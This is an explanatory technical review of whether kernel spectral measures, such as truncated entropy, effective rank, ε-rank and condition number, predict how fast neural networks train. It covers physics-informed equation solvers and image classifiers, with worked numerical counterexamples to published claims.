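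| Equation and model | Cut-off | Automatic differentiation | Finite differences | Better training error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1D Poisson, random features | 10⁻¹² | 0.4183 | 0.1995 | Automatic |
| 2D Poisson, random features | 10⁻¹³ | 0.3342 | 0.3122 | Automatic, slightly |
| Biharmonic, random features | 10⁻¹³ | 0.4460 | 0.1895 | Automatic, clearly |
| 1D Poisson, deep network with random inner layers | 10⁻¹³ | 0.2197 | 0.1293 | Automatic |
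| 1D Poisson, two-layer network | 10⁻⁵ | 0.2606 | 0.5785 | Automatic, later in training |
| 2D Poisson, two-layer network | 10⁻⁴ | 0.4460 | 0.3336 | Automatic, slightly |
| Biharmonic, two-layer network | 10⁻² | 0.6720 | 0.5058 | Automatic |
| 1D Poisson, deep network | 10⁻⁸ | 0.2410 | 0.2043 (three-point), 0.1911 (five-point) | Automatic, later in training |
| Allen–Cahn, deep network | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.2059 | 0.1810 | Automatic |

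The fifth row contradicts the claim, because finite differences have the higher truncated entropy there but trained more slowly. The paper's text, however, states that automatic differentiation has the much higher entropy. Both values appear in the same order in the August 2024 version by Chen, Yang and colleagues and in the journal version. An earlier version, which reports all its entropies on a different scale, has the expected order for this experiment, with 0.0250 for automatic differentiation and 0.0021 for finite differences. The labels may therefore be swapped, but the values as published count against the claim.

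For the models with fixed inner weights, truncated entropy seems to reflect little more than the number of singular values kept. The large singular values are almost equal for both methods, so the entropy before normalisation should be too. The difference in truncated entropy should therefore come from the divisor, ln e(a).

The published values fit this account closely. In the biharmonic model, which has 500 features, the unnormalised entropy for finite differences was 0.1895 × ln 500, or 1.18, if the method kept all 500 singular values. Automatic differentiation has the same unnormalised entropy if it kept 14, because 0.4460 × ln 14 is also 1.18. In the deep network with random inner layers, the two entropies match if finite differences kept all 50 values and automatic differentiation kept 10. In the two-dimensional Poisson problem, they match if finite differences kept all 100 and automatic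 differentiation kept about 74. Two dimensions allow many more smooth patterns, so automatic differentiation also uses most of its 100 features, and the gap between the methods is small.

These counts do not appear in the paper, but if they are right, the effective cut-off number alone would rank the methods the same way. A low truncated entropy would then be a sign that the solver has kept many noisy directions. That is useful to know when using a direct solver, but it does not show that an uneven spectrum itself raises the training error.

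In the deep Poisson network, the five-point formula gives a truncated entropy further from the value for automatic differentiation than the three-point formula does. If the error of the formula lowered truncated entropy, the five-point value should be closer, because the five-point formula is more accurate, with an error proportional to h⁴. The result fits the rounding explanation, because the five-point formula amplifies rounding errors slightly more. This evidence is weaker than that from the random-feature models, because the kernels come from separately trained networks.

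All nine comparisons are between the same two methods, and automatic differentiation trained better every time. A rule that always picks it would be right nine times, while truncated entropy correctly predicts the better method eight times. A stronger test would be whether larger differences in entropy accompany larger differences in training error. Chen, Yang and colleagues offer some support for this, pointing to small differences in both for the two-dimensional Poisson equation and larger ones for the biharmonic equation. But they show the training errors only as curves, and they give one pair of entropies per experiment with no spread over random draws. These results are too few to establish how much a given difference in truncated entropy changes the error.

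### Why would larger eigenvalues slow training?

For networks that train every layer, Chen, Yang and colleagues argue that the many small eigenvalues of the finite-difference kernel slow gradient descent. They observed that finite differences train at a similar speed to exact derivatives at first but fall behind later, when the small eigenvalues matter most.

But these eigenvalues are larger than they are under automatic differentiation, and a larger eigenvalue normally makes its own mode train faster. For example, the method in *Trace Regularity PINNs* (2025) changes how the loss measures error at the boundary, which mainly increases the small eigenvalues of the boundary kernel. Training then converges faster, according to a lemma in the paper.

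The argument of Chen, Yang and colleagues depends on which modes contain the residual. Theorem 1 applies to a late stage of training and assumes that the residual lies entirely in modes whose eigenvalues are between two fractions, a and b, of the largest. Modes with eigenvalues above this range have already converged, and the theorem assumes that modes below it have zero error throughout training.

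The assumption about the lower modes can reverse the result. Suppose the kernel eigenvalues are 1, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁹ for automatic differentiation, and 1, 10⁻⁴ and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for finite differences. In the window from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, the mean eigenvalue is 10⁻⁴ for automatic differentiation and 6 × 10⁻⁵ for finite differences. Automatic differentiation therefore appears faster, even though none of its eigenvalues is larger than the corresponding one for finite differences.

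Suppose next that the first mode has converged and the squared residual is split equally between the other two. After gradient flow runs for a time of 20,000, 51% of this loss remains under automatic differentiation and 23% under finite differences. Finite differences do better because they slowly reduce the residual along the third mode, which automatic differentiation hardly reduces at all. Automatic differentiation does better only if the residual has little or no component along that mode. With no such component, 1.8% of its loss remains.

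This could happen in practice, because the two kernels have different eigenvectors and the target has different coefficients along each set. A smooth residual might lie almost entirely along the leading modes of one kernel but spread into the noisy modes of the other. Measuring the residual's components along the eigenvectors would show whether this happens, but Chen, Yang and colleagues report only the eigenvalues and the loss curves.

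### From the mean eigenvalue to truncated entropy

If the squared residual components in the window are all equal, the loss falls at a rate of twice the mean eigenvalue. When they differ, Theorem 1 gives only upper and lower bounds on the loss. The upper bound multiplies the mean eigenvalue by η, the smallest ratio of the weakest to the strongest squared component during the period. The lower bound uses ζ, the largest ratio of the strongest to the weakest. Chen, Yang and colleagues assume that η and ζ are similar for both methods when they compare them.

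Even if the components start out equal, they decay at different rates. In their August 2024 version, Chen, Yang and colleagues placed the window between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ of the largest eigenvalue, so the fastest mode in it can decay ten times as fast as the slowest. With a fixed kernel, by the time the slowest mode has lost half its squared residual, the fastest has 1/1,024 of its own left. The ratio between them is then 1/512, and the theorem allows a rate from 1/512 to 512 times the one implied by the mean. Bounds this wide cannot show which method trains faster. The derivation also expands the residual in the eigenvectors of AAᵀ, although the training dynamics depend on G, which includes the inner weights as well.

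The final step connects the mean eigenvalue to truncated entropy H(a) through the approximation

(ln e(a)/e(a)) H(a) ≈ mean eigenvalue in the window.

The paper does not derive this relation, and the relation cannot hold in general. Multiplying every eigenvalue by ten multiplies the right side by ten but leaves the left side unchanged. The left side, which is the entropy of all the kept eigenvalues divided by their number, also depends mostly on the largest eigenvalues, which the right side excludes.

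For example, if the eigenvalues are 1, 0.1, 10⁻⁴ and 2 × 10⁻⁵ and the window is the same as before, the left side is 0.076 and the right side is 0.00006. Theorem 1 therefore relates training speed to the mean eigenvalue in a window, under restrictive assumptions, but does not show that truncated entropy measures training speed. For trained networks, the evidence for truncated entropy is the five comparisons in the table, one of which has the wrong order.

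### Choosing the cut-off

Chen, Yang and colleagues chose their cut-offs partly by looking at the results, for random-feature models as well as trained networks. For the one-dimensional random-feature model, they picked 10⁻¹² because keeping more singular values raised the training error. Using truncated entropy to predict training error would require a rule that fixes the cut-off before the error is known.

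One possible rule is to place the cut-off above the rounding noise of both matrices. In the estimate for 1,000 points, the noise reaches about 10⁻¹¹ of the largest singular value for finite differences and about 10⁻¹⁶ for automatic differentiation. A shared cut-off of 10⁻¹² therefore excludes the noise from the automatic-differentiation matrix but keeps some in the finite-difference matrix. A cut-off of 10⁻¹⁰ would keep almost the same smooth modes in both, and their truncated entropies would nearly agree.

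Chen, Yang and colleagues report using single precision for the trained networks, which gives a relative rounding error of about 10⁻⁷. If they also computed the kernel matrices in single precision, the eigenvalues near the cut-offs of 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁰ are mostly rounding noise.

The loss from truncation depends on the target, whatever rule sets the cut-off. *KernelOnet* (2026) makes this point about a different model, which truncates a kernel matrix before training. In that model, keeping nearly 100% of the sum of squared singular values does not guarantee a lossless truncation, because the kernel expansion must also be able to represent the solution.

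### Finite differences with a calibrated step

If rounding causes much of the difference, a better choice of h or more precise arithmetic should reduce it. Mikulski and Uhl (2026), in *Derivative Computation in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, tested both and disputed the conclusion that automatic differentiation is essential. They model the error of a finite difference for a derivative of order k as

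error ≈ αh² + βε_m/hᵏ,

where ε_m is the spacing between 1 and the next number the computer can store, and α and β depend on the function. A large step increases the first term, and a small step increases the rounding term. The best step is proportional to ε_m^(1/(k+2)). Leaving out the constant of proportionality gives these values:

| Derivative | Single precision | Double precision |
|---|---|---|
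| Second | 0.019 | 0.00012 |
| Fourth | 0.070 | 0.0025 |

The constant changes as the network learns, so Mikulski and Uhl find the best step by experiment. They try a range of steps, compare each result with automatic differentiation at a sample of points, and keep the step with the smallest error. They repeat this every 4,000 iterations in a run of 20,000.

Their networks have four hidden layers with tanh activations. The next table gives the relative error of the solution in percent, with 95% confidence intervals, averaged over 26 random starts for the first three problems and 10 for the plate. The Burgers equation describes a simple fluid that develops a shock, and the plate equation describes the bending of a thin plate under a load.

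| Problem | Highest derivative | Precision | Automatic differentiation | Finite differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D Poisson | Second | Single | 1.41 ± 0.13 | 1.40 ± 0.16 |
| 2D heat | Second | Single | 2.56 ± 0.13 | 2.66 ± 0.16 |
| Burgers | Second | Single | 0.52 ± 0.12 | 0.62 ± 0.12 |
| Plate | Fourth | Double | 0.0477 ± 0.0071 | 0.0482 ± 0.0081 |
| Plate | Fourth | Single | 0.0523 ± 0.0069 | 0.098 ± 0.043 |

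The gap is sizeable only for the plate in single precision, and it disappears in double precision. In double precision, finite differences also took 44 minutes instead of 133 and used less than a fifth of the memory. For the Burgers equation, using separate steps for first and second derivatives lowered the finite-difference error to 0.52%.

The plate result suggests a cause for the gap Chen, Yang and colleagues found in their two-layer biharmonic network. They trained it in single precision with a fixed finite-difference step of h = 1/32, about half the table's value for a fourth derivative, which makes 1/h⁴ about one million. If the terms the network adds up are of order 1, rounding errors of 6 × 10⁻⁸ become errors of at least a few hundredths in the computed derivative. The target is between 0.37 and 2.7, so this noise alone could stop the training error from falling much further.

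Mikulski and Uhl did not measure truncated entropy or compare final training errors, so their results don't directly test the claim about either. They also drew new sample points at every iteration, whereas Chen, Yang and colleagues used fixed grids. In the problems with second derivatives, the solution error was still about 0.5% to 3% at the end of training, and a difference in the slowest modes might become visible only at lower errors. The results do show that finite differences need not give a worse solution when the step size suits the numerical precision.

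Mikulski and Uhl review other studies, of fluid flow, in which networks using finite differences were more accurate or converged faster. The training errors of the two methods also measure different things. According to Mikulski and Uhl, *The Ill-Posed Foundations of Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Their Finite-Difference Variants* (2026) proves that neither loss has a unique minimiser. But zero loss with finite differences on a fixed grid gives an exact solution of the discretised equation, while zero loss with automatic differentiation means only that the network satisfies the original equation at the sample points.

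Chen, the study's first author, repeats the claim about truncated entropy in a 2025 doctoral thesis, *Overcoming Training Challenges in Neural Network based PDE Solvers*, but then uses another spectral measure, effective rank, to assess how difficult the networks in these solvers are to train.

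## Does raising the effective rank speed up training?

Testing whether a flatter spectrum speeds up training requires changing the spectrum and measuring the loss. Chen, Zhou and colleagues did this for networks that solve differential equations, and concluded that a higher effective rank of the kernel matrix makes the training error fall faster. Their networks trained faster after two changes that raised the effective rank, but both changes also made the features better suited to the target, which could explain much of the speedup.

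### Diagonal systems with the same extremes

The simplest test uses the diagonal systems described earlier, Ax = b with the diagonal entries of A ranging from 1 to 256, in which the loss fell faster when the effective rank was higher. Every run uses the same random vector b, and the eigenvectors of a diagonal matrix are the coordinate axes, so the target coefficients also stay the same. Any difference in the loss must therefore come from the entries between the extremes, which makes this test cleaner than any of the experiments on networks.

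However, the runs lasted only 100 steps, which is too short for the smallest entry to matter. Even at the largest stable learning rate, 100 steps shrink the slowest component of the residual by only 0.3%. The condition number describes how fast that component shrinks, so it could not predict the loss in these runs.

Effective rank can also put such systems in the wrong order. The table compares two systems of 100 equations with extremes of 256 and 1. All the entries of b have the same size, x starts at zero, and the learning rate is chosen so that one step removes the component for the largest entry.

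| | One entry of 256, 98 of 4, one of 1 | 20 entries of 256, 80 of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 31.5 | 22.1 |
| Loss left after 100 steps | 94% | 80% |
| Loss left after 10,000 steps | 1.5% | 59% |

Each of the 98 entries of 4 is small, but together they make up 60% of the total, so they raise the effective rank. They hardly affect the loss in 100 steps.

### Splitting the domain and widening the weights

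Chen, Zhou and colleagues used two techniques from the random feature method to raise the effective rank of actual networks. One is to split the domain into patches. Each patch has its own random features, computed after rescaling the patch to the interval from −1 to 1, and a window function sets them to zero outside the patch.

If the windows have sharp edges, features from different patches never overlap, and the kernel matrix consists of separate blocks, one per patch. Each stretched patch looks like the original problem with fewer points and fewer features. With enough of both, every block therefore has nearly the same shares pₖ (eigenvalues divided by their sum) as the unsplit kernel. Splitting the domain into J patches divides each share by J and repeats it J times, so the entropy becomes

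−Σ J(pₖ/J) ln(pₖ/J) = H + ln J.

The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy, so it grows by a factor of J.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues prove that two patches have similar eigenvalues. With N points and M units, the square root of the summed squared differences between their eigenvalues is at most √2N/√M with high probability. This bound is loose, because for the 256 points and 1,024 tanh units in their experiment it allows a difference of 11.3, while one patch's eigenvalues sum to less than 64. The measured effective rank nevertheless followed the predicted straight line on a logarithmic plot for 2, 4, 8 and 16 patches. They warn against using too many patches, because each then has too few points and features.

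The other technique draws the inner weights from a wider range, −R to R, which makes the features steeper and less alike. In the same setup, the effective rank rose as R increased from 2 to 16, though no theorem supports this result. When R is small, adding more units is a poor substitute for increasing R.

### Results on regression and the Helmholtz equation

Chen, Zhou and colleagues then trained all the layers of such networks on two problems. The first is regression on (1 − x²/2)cos(30(x + x³/2)), a wave whose frequency rises from 30 in the middle of the interval to 75 at its ends. The second is the Helmholtz equation u″ + 100u = f, whose solution is a sum of sine waves plus a straight line.

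| Problem | Weight range R | Patches | Effective rank at the start | Effective rank at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 1 | 1 | 1.725 | 3.036 |
| Regression | 9 | 1 | 2.214 | 3.119 |
| Regression | 1 | 8 | 13.26 | 17.30 |
| Regression | 9 | 8 | 16.78 | 17.99 |
| Helmholtz | 1 | 1 | 1.731 | 1.693 |
| Helmholtz | 6 | 1 | 1.768 | 1.816 |
| Helmholtz | 1 | 4 | 2.112 | 1.660 |
| Helmholtz | 6 | 4 | 11.79 | 11.95 |

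In the regression problem, the settings with a higher effective rank reduced the loss faster. In the Helmholtz problem, the loss fell much faster with patches and wide weights than without them. The losses appear only as curves, so the results don't quantify how training time depends on effective rank.

In the regression problem, splitting the domain into eight patches raises the initial effective rank by a factor of 7.7, roughly as predicted. In the Helmholtz problem, four patches raise it by a factor of only 1.2. The derivation assumes fixed features fitted directly to a target, whereas in the Helmholtz problem the inner weights also train and the equation differentiates the features twice. Wider weights alone also barely change the effective rank in this problem, but combining them with domain splitting raises it substantially.

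The Helmholtz network with four patches and narrow weights had the second-highest effective rank of the four networks at the start, at 2.112, but its effective rank fell to 1.660 during training, the lowest of the four. A ranking by effective rank therefore depends on when it is calculated, which is a problem for prediction.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues also say that the loss of a physics-informed neural network (PINN) consistently has a lower effective rank than ordinary regression. The only setting the two problems share, one patch with R = 1, does not support this at the start of training, when the effective ranks are 1.731 and 1.725. The gap appears later in training, and the other settings differ between the two problems in both the number of patches and the weight range.

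The same techniques helped in larger tests, which report errors in the solution instead of effective ranks. For a steady Burgers equation, networks with 512 hidden units had a relative error of 2.52 with narrow weights and no patches. The error fell to 0.109 with weights between −8 and 8, and to 0.0035 with eight patches and weights between −4 and 4.

### What splitting does to the target

A simple target shows why these gains are hard to attribute to the spectrum. Suppose the target is x² on the interval from −1 to 1, and we split the interval into eight patches. On a patch centred at c, x equals c + y/8, where y is the stretched coordinate, so the target becomes

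x² = c² + cy/4 + y²/64.

The curved part is 64 times smaller than in the unsplit problem. The eigenvalues within each patch, relative to the largest, are unchanged. Gradient descent finishes sooner because less of the target lies in the slow modes.

Over the whole domain, the same change looks like a flatter spectrum, because every eigenvalue now appears eight times. Both descriptions are correct and give the same loss, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the spectrum from the effect of the target coefficients.

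Widening the weight distribution has a similar side effect because it makes the features steeper. Steep features can produce a rapid wave without the enormous output weights that gentle features require. The regression target is a rapid wave, so wider weights should help fit it regardless of how they change the effective rank.

### Loss and ε-rank rise and fall in steps

Yang and colleagues tracked a different measure during training, the ε-rank of the last hidden layer. They fitted cos x + cos 2x + cos 30x with networks of two or four hidden layers, each 25 or 50 units wide. The loss stayed level for thousands of iterations while the ε-rank was constant, then dropped quickly as the ε-rank rose. They call this the staircase phenomenon. It appeared with four activation functions and when a network solved the Allen–Cahn equation.

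They explain it with a lower bound on the loss. Suppose a network with n units in its last hidden layer has an ε-rank of p, and its squared output weights add up to at most C. As described earlier, some network with only p units in that layer can nearly reproduce it. The network therefore cannot fit the target much better than the best p-unit network can:

√loss ≥ (1/C_S)[d_p − √(C(p + 1)(n − p)²ε)].

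Here d_p is the distance from the true solution to the nearest p-unit network, and the loss is an integral over the whole domain. The constant C_S measures how much an error in satisfying the equation can affect the solution. It equals 1 when the network fits a function directly.

For 50 units, an ε-rank of 10, C = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁸, the square root inside the brackets is 0.013. If the best ten-unit network misses the target by 0.1, the loss cannot fall below about 0.0075 until the ε-rank rises. With C = 100, the square root grows to 0.13, and the bound no longer rules out any value of the loss.

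By the theorem, a low loss requires a higher ε-rank when a small network cannot fit the target. A higher ε-rank does not guarantee a low loss, because a network with 50 independent units can still have the wrong output weights. In the experiments, the loss of a network with four layers of 25 units dropped sharply again after the network's ε-rank had reached its maximum.

The number of sample points can affect both the ε-rank and the loss. Yang and colleagues trained a network on a heat equation with 1,000 sample points inside the domain and 1,000 for the initial condition. The ε-rank became very low and the loss stayed high. With 2,500 and 10,000 points, both followed the usual staircase pattern. Only the sampling changed, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the low ε-rank kept the loss high or the shortage of points caused both.

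### Starting with a higher ε-rank

Changing the starting weights is a more direct test, because the network can still represent the same functions. The standard method, Xavier initialisation, draws small weights, so for a one-dimensional input the output of each first-layer tanh unit is nearly a straight line. A straight line has only two coefficients, so the ε-rank starts at about 2.

Yang and colleagues instead set the jth unit of the first layer to tanh(n(x − xⱼ)/2), with the centres xⱼ spread evenly over the interval. Each unit's output changes quickly near its centre and is almost flat elsewhere. On the three-cosine target, the loss reached 10⁻⁴ in 1,000 iterations, compared with 10,000 for the standard initialization. With the new initialization, a network with two layers of 30 units did better than one with four layers of 50 units and the standard initialization.

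Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Structured First-Layer Initialization Pre-Training Techniques to Accelerate Training Process Based on ε-Rank*, extended this method to more inputs and other activation functions. They write each first-layer unit as σ(γ(αᵢ·x + cᵢ)), where αᵢ sets its direction, cᵢ its position and γ its steepness. For n units in d dimensions they recommend

γ = C(n^(1/d) − 1)/|Ω|^(1/d),

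where |Ω| is the volume of the domain and C is between 0.5 and 2. After the start, all the weights train as usual.

In one test, Tang and colleagues fitted a two-dimensional function made of slow and fast cosine waves, using networks with Gaussian, tanh, cosine or hat-shaped units in the first layer. All four versions started with a high ε-rank and trained faster than the standard network. The cosine version did best, which they attribute to its match with the target, a property the ε-rank does not measure.

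Their most striking result is for fluid in a square box with a moving lid, at a Reynolds number of 3,200. The relative error in the flow speed was 3.75% with the new first layer and 88.3% without it. But in earlier work the same architecture reached 4.21% with random Fourier features, another way of making its inputs more varied. The smoothed boundary condition alone accounts for an error of 2.59%, which leaves little room for improvement.

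Tang and colleagues used the Gaussian version in all their tests on differential equations. It replaces the first layer's units with localised bumps, so, unlike the tanh version, it also changes which functions the network can represent.

### Boundary functions and the participation ratio

Xie and colleagues also varied the spectrum, by changing the function B in the approximate solution u = A + B·N. Here N is the network, A has the required boundary values and B is zero at the boundary, so u satisfies the boundary condition exactly. The choice of B changes the kernel. They computed the spectrum before training networks with two hidden layers of 500 units, then compared several spectral measures with the final error in the solution.

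| Diffusion problem | Boundary functions tested | Correlation of participation ratio with solution error | Correlation of condition number with solution error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dimension | 25, of which 4 failed | −0.671 | Weak |
| Two dimensions | 16 | −0.987 | Weak, positive |
| Three dimensions | 13 | −0.736 | Strong, positive |

The participation ratio was the best predictor in each case, though the condition number was also useful in three dimensions. The condition number did worse partly because of numerical noise. Across 1,000 random starts of the same network on 100 points, 99% of the condition numbers lay between 7 × 10⁸ and 2 × 10¹¹, while 99% of the participation ratios lay between 1.09 and 1.14.

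How fast the boundary functions rise near the boundary could also produce these correlations. The network has to represent u/B, where u is the solution. In the one-dimensional problem, u = sin(πx)cos(2πx), which rises in proportion to x near the left boundary. If B also rises in proportion to x, u/B is smooth and bounded. If B rises as x², u/B diverges as 1/x, and no ordinary network can match it all the way to the boundary.

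The three families that reliably gave errors below 10⁻³ (rational, exponential and hyperbolic tangent) rise in proportion to x for every parameter value tested. The two unreliable families, powers of x(1 − x) and powers of sin(πx), do so only when the exponent is 1. We would therefore expect the one-dimensional results from the shape of the functions even if the spectrum had no influence.

Xie and colleagues describe the participation ratio as a predictor of training convergence, but their correlations are with solution error. In three dimensions, the networks with asymmetric boundary functions had a low participation ratio and a mean solution error of 1.02, but reached a low training loss. For these networks, the participation ratio correctly predicted the solution error but not the training error.

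### Networks with learnable activation functions

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network learns the shapes of its activation functions. In *Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis to Probe Convergence in Physics-informed Neural Solvers*, Faroughi and Mostajeran (2025) compared standard PINNs with Kolmogorov–Arnold networks whose activation functions were sums of Chebyshev polynomials. On a diffusion equation, with about 460 parameters each, the Kolmogorov–Arnold network had a relative error of 0.0022 and the PINN had one of 0.0086. The eigenvalues of the Kolmogorov–Arnold network's tangent kernel covered a broad range throughout training, while those of the PINN's kernel fell.

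These comparisons are less informative about cause, because a new architecture changes the eigenvalues, the eigenvectors and the functions the model can represent all at once. Faroughi and Mostajeran also judge the spectra from plots, without a summary number to compare with the errors.

They also split the time interval and solved the pieces one after another. For the Allen–Cahn equation, the relative error fell from 0.51 with one interval to 0.0079 with two and 0.0062 with four, and the kernels became better conditioned. For a vibrating beam, the error rose from 7.6 with one interval to 9.6 with two, then fell to 0.036 with four. A shorter interval also contains less of the solution's variation, so splitting simplifies the target as well as improving the spectrum.

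Faroughi and Mostajeran's most useful evidence on cause comes from changing only the optimiser. On a Helmholtz equation, the same Kolmogorov–Arnold network had an error of 0.066 with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, and 0.0048 with L-BFGS. They report that the eigenvalues changed smoothly under Adam, and conclude that a well-conditioned spectrum does not guarantee an accurate solution. L-BFGS estimates the curvature of the loss from recent steps and uses it to adjust its steps in each direction, which partly compensates for an uneven spectrum.

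### Changing the eigenvalues and nothing else

Preconditioning makes that compensation explicit by applying a linear transformation to the parameters or the residual, so that gradient descent works with a more even spectrum. If the transformation of the parameters is invertible, the model can still represent the same functions, which makes preconditioning a better test of whether the spectrum causes slow training.

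Sine features allow a nearly perfect test. Suppose a model uses sin x, sin 2x, …, sin 10x to solve the Poisson equation, with evenly spaced sample points at which these features are perpendicular and equally long. Differentiating the kth feature twice multiplies it by −k², so its eigenvalue is proportional to k⁴. Replacing each output weight aₖ with bₖ/k² and training bₖ by gradient descent makes all ten eigenvalues equal. The eigenvectors remain the same sine patterns, and the target coefficients do not change.

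| | Original weights | Rescaled weights |
|---|---|---|
| Condition number | 10,000 | 1 |
| Effective rank | 4.7 | 10 |
| Steps to halve the slowest component | About 6,900 | 1 |

The speedup here can only come from the eigenvalues. The condition number reflects the size of the speedup much better than the effective rank, which only doubles. The slowest mode is sin x, so the smoothest target is the hardest to learn, and an effective rank of 4.7 out of 10 is little indication of this.

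*An operator preconditioning perspective on training in physics-informed machine learning* (2023) tested this kind of rescaling on the Poisson, Helmholtz and linear advection equations. Choosing the scale of each parameter from the spectrum of the differential operator improved training significantly in all three. The analysis covers linear equations and training with a fixed kernel. According to *Numerical analysis of physics-informed neural networks and related models* (2024), the more general aim is for the model's kernel to approximate the inverse of the differential operator combined with its adjoint (the counterpart of a matrix transpose). The kernel and the combined operator then nearly cancel, leaving eigenvalues of similar size.

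The alternative is to transform the residual. Hirsch and Pichi (2025), in *Convergence and Sketching-Based Efficient Computation of Neural Tangent Kernel Weights*, write the weighted loss as ½rᵀΛr, where Λ is a matrix of weights. Under gradient flow, the residual then obeys

dr/dt = −GΛr.

The network and its kernel matrix G are unchanged at any given parameter values, but GΛ now determines the speed of training. If Λ could equal tr(G)G⁻¹, every component of the residual would shrink at the same rate, so the target coefficients would no longer affect training speed.

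That ideal is unattainable when some eigenvalues of G are practically zero, as they usually are in PINNs, because G⁻¹ then has enormous entries. The weights that Wang and colleagues proposed, one for the equation and one for the boundary, are a crude substitute. Hirsch and Pichi prove that gradient descent with such changing weights converges, in the sense that the average squared gradient approaches zero, but they assume that the eigenvalues of G stay above a positive minimum.

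Wen, Mishra and Zeinhofer (2026) apply the idea to neural operators, networks that map each problem in a family of equations to its solution, in *Preconditioned Physics-Informed Neural Operator Training*. They transform the residual with multigrid, a standard numerical method that combines coarse and fine grids. For elliptic equations such as Poisson's, the conditioning of their loss no longer worsens as the grid gets finer. On the Poisson, Allen–Cahn and stationary Stokes equations, the trained networks were 4 to 25 times more accurate than those from earlier physics-informed methods, and as accurate as networks trained on known solutions. The method works with any neural operator architecture, so the gain does not depend on a special choice of features. Solution accuracy is a fairer comparison than training loss, because a transformed loss weighs errors differently from the original.

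## Do spectral measures predict training outside equation solving?

Outside equation solving, most tests of spectral measures use image classifiers. In one, the condition number of the NTK matrix predicted how deep a very wide network could be before it stopped fitting its training images. Most later studies instead compared the spectrum with accuracy on new images, and their results vary widely between families of networks.

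### How deep a network can train

*Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz, 2019) studies very wide, very deep networks. If the condition number κ grows without limit as depth increases, gradient descent makes almost no progress on the slow modes once the network is deep enough.

Whether κ grows depends on the variance of the starting weights and biases. This variance determines χ₁, the factor by which each layer multiplies the squared distance between the network's responses to two nearly identical inputs. If χ₁ is below 1, the responses to all inputs become more alike with each layer, and the entries of the NTK matrix become nearly equal. The matrix then has one large eigenvalue, whose eigenvector has the same value at every training point, and many tiny ones. If χ₁ is above 1, even similar inputs end up with very different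 responses, and the matrix approaches a multiple of the identity.

For N training points and activation functions like tanh, this gives three phases:

| Phase | χ₁ | Condition number as depth grows | Predicted training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | Below 1 | Grows exponentially | Fails beyond a certain depth |
| Critical | 1 | Approaches (N + 2)/2 | Works at any depth |
| Chaotic | Above 1 | Approaches 1 | Works at any depth |

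In the ordered phase, κ grows as 1/(Lχ₁ᴸ), where L is the number of layers. The predicted limit on depth is of order

ξ₁ = −1/ln χ₁.

The limit is 9.5 layers for χ₁ = 0.9 and about 100 layers for χ₁ = 0.99. At χ₁ = 0.9, going from 50 to 100 layers multiplies κ by about 97.

To test the prediction, Xiao and colleagues trained finite-width convolutional networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They varied depth and weight variance over a 20 × 20 grid and trained each network at one tenth of its theoretical maximum learning rate. In the ordered phase, training accuracy fell with depth, and ξ₁ correctly described where training began to fail. Deep in the chaotic phase, every network reached perfect training accuracy.

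The experiment measures training accuracy, the share of training images that the network classifies correctly. This is a coarser measure of training than the size of the residual. The experiment shows that κ can locate a breakdown in training when κ changes by orders of magnitude across it, but not whether κ could rank two networks whose condition numbers differ by a factor of two.

The same networks show why test accuracy is a poor substitute. In the chaotic phase, where κ is close to its ideal value of 1, test accuracy was only around 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. Xiao and colleagues conclude that very deep, wide networks face a trade-off between good conditioning and good predictions on new data.

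### Ranking architectures without training them

Neural architecture search is the automated search for good network designs. Most of its computing time goes to training the candidates, so a number that could rank them before training would save much of that time. *Neural Architecture Search on ImageNet in Four GPU Hours* (Chen, Gong and Wang, 2021) proposed the NTK condition number for this purpose. Its method, TE-NAS, computes the condition number from the starting weights, without labels.

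In a test on NAS-Bench-201, a public table of 15,625 small convolutional architectures and their accuracies after training, Kendall's τ between condition number and test accuracy was −0.42. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so the architecture with the smaller condition number was more accurate in about 71% of pairs.

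The search also uses the number of regions in which a ReLU network is linear, which had a τ of 0.5 with test accuracy. TE-NAS starts from a large network containing every possible operation and removes operations one by one according to the sum of the two rankings. On CIFAR-10, it found architectures with an average test accuracy of 93.9% in 26 minutes on one graphics processor. The best architecture in the table reaches 94.37%, and a standard residual network reaches 93.97%. Because the search combines two measures, this result doesn't show how much the condition number contributed.

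*Neural Tangent Kernel: A Survey* (2022) points out that the method assumes that performance follows trainability and that trainability follows the condition number κ. The main support for the first assumption is that a network that cannot be trained will perform badly. This justifies using κ to discard untrainable candidates, which the survey considers κ's main use, but not to choose among good ones.

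### Other architectures and other starting weights

Mok, Na and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying the Neural Tangent Kernel from a Practical Perspective*, checked whether such correlations hold beyond NAS-Bench-201. They tested the NTK matrix's condition number and two measures of its size, the mean of its entries and its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues). They sampled 1,000 architectures from each of several collections and compared these measures at the start of training with final test accuracy.

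The argument for the Frobenius norm is weak even in theory. The smallest eigenvalue sets the slowest rate of training and cannot exceed the norm, so a tiny norm implies slow training at a given learning rate. But a large norm does not imply fast training. A kernel with eigenvalues 100 and 0.001 has a much larger norm than one with eigenvalues 1 and 1, yet its slowest mode is far slower.

Mok and colleagues reproduced the published correlations for the mean and the condition number on NAS-Bench-201. All three measures did noticeably worse on the other collections, which contain more complicated architectures. On two of those collections, the mean and the Frobenius norm correlated negatively with test accuracy, although their proponents expected positive correlations.

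The results also depended on details that have little to do with the architecture. On NAS-Bench-201, the condition number remained fairly predictive under three ways of drawing the starting weights, but the other two measures lost their predictive value when the weights came from a plain Gaussian distribution. The results also varied with the statistics used for batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network. The condition number generally did best with fixed statistics, and the size measures did best with statistics from the current images.

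In another test, Mok and colleagues divided the NAS-Bench-201 architectures into ten groups by accuracy and ranked those within each group. In most groups, the correlations varied widely between random samples. This fits the view in the survey that the condition number is more useful for ruling out poor architectures than for finding the best one.

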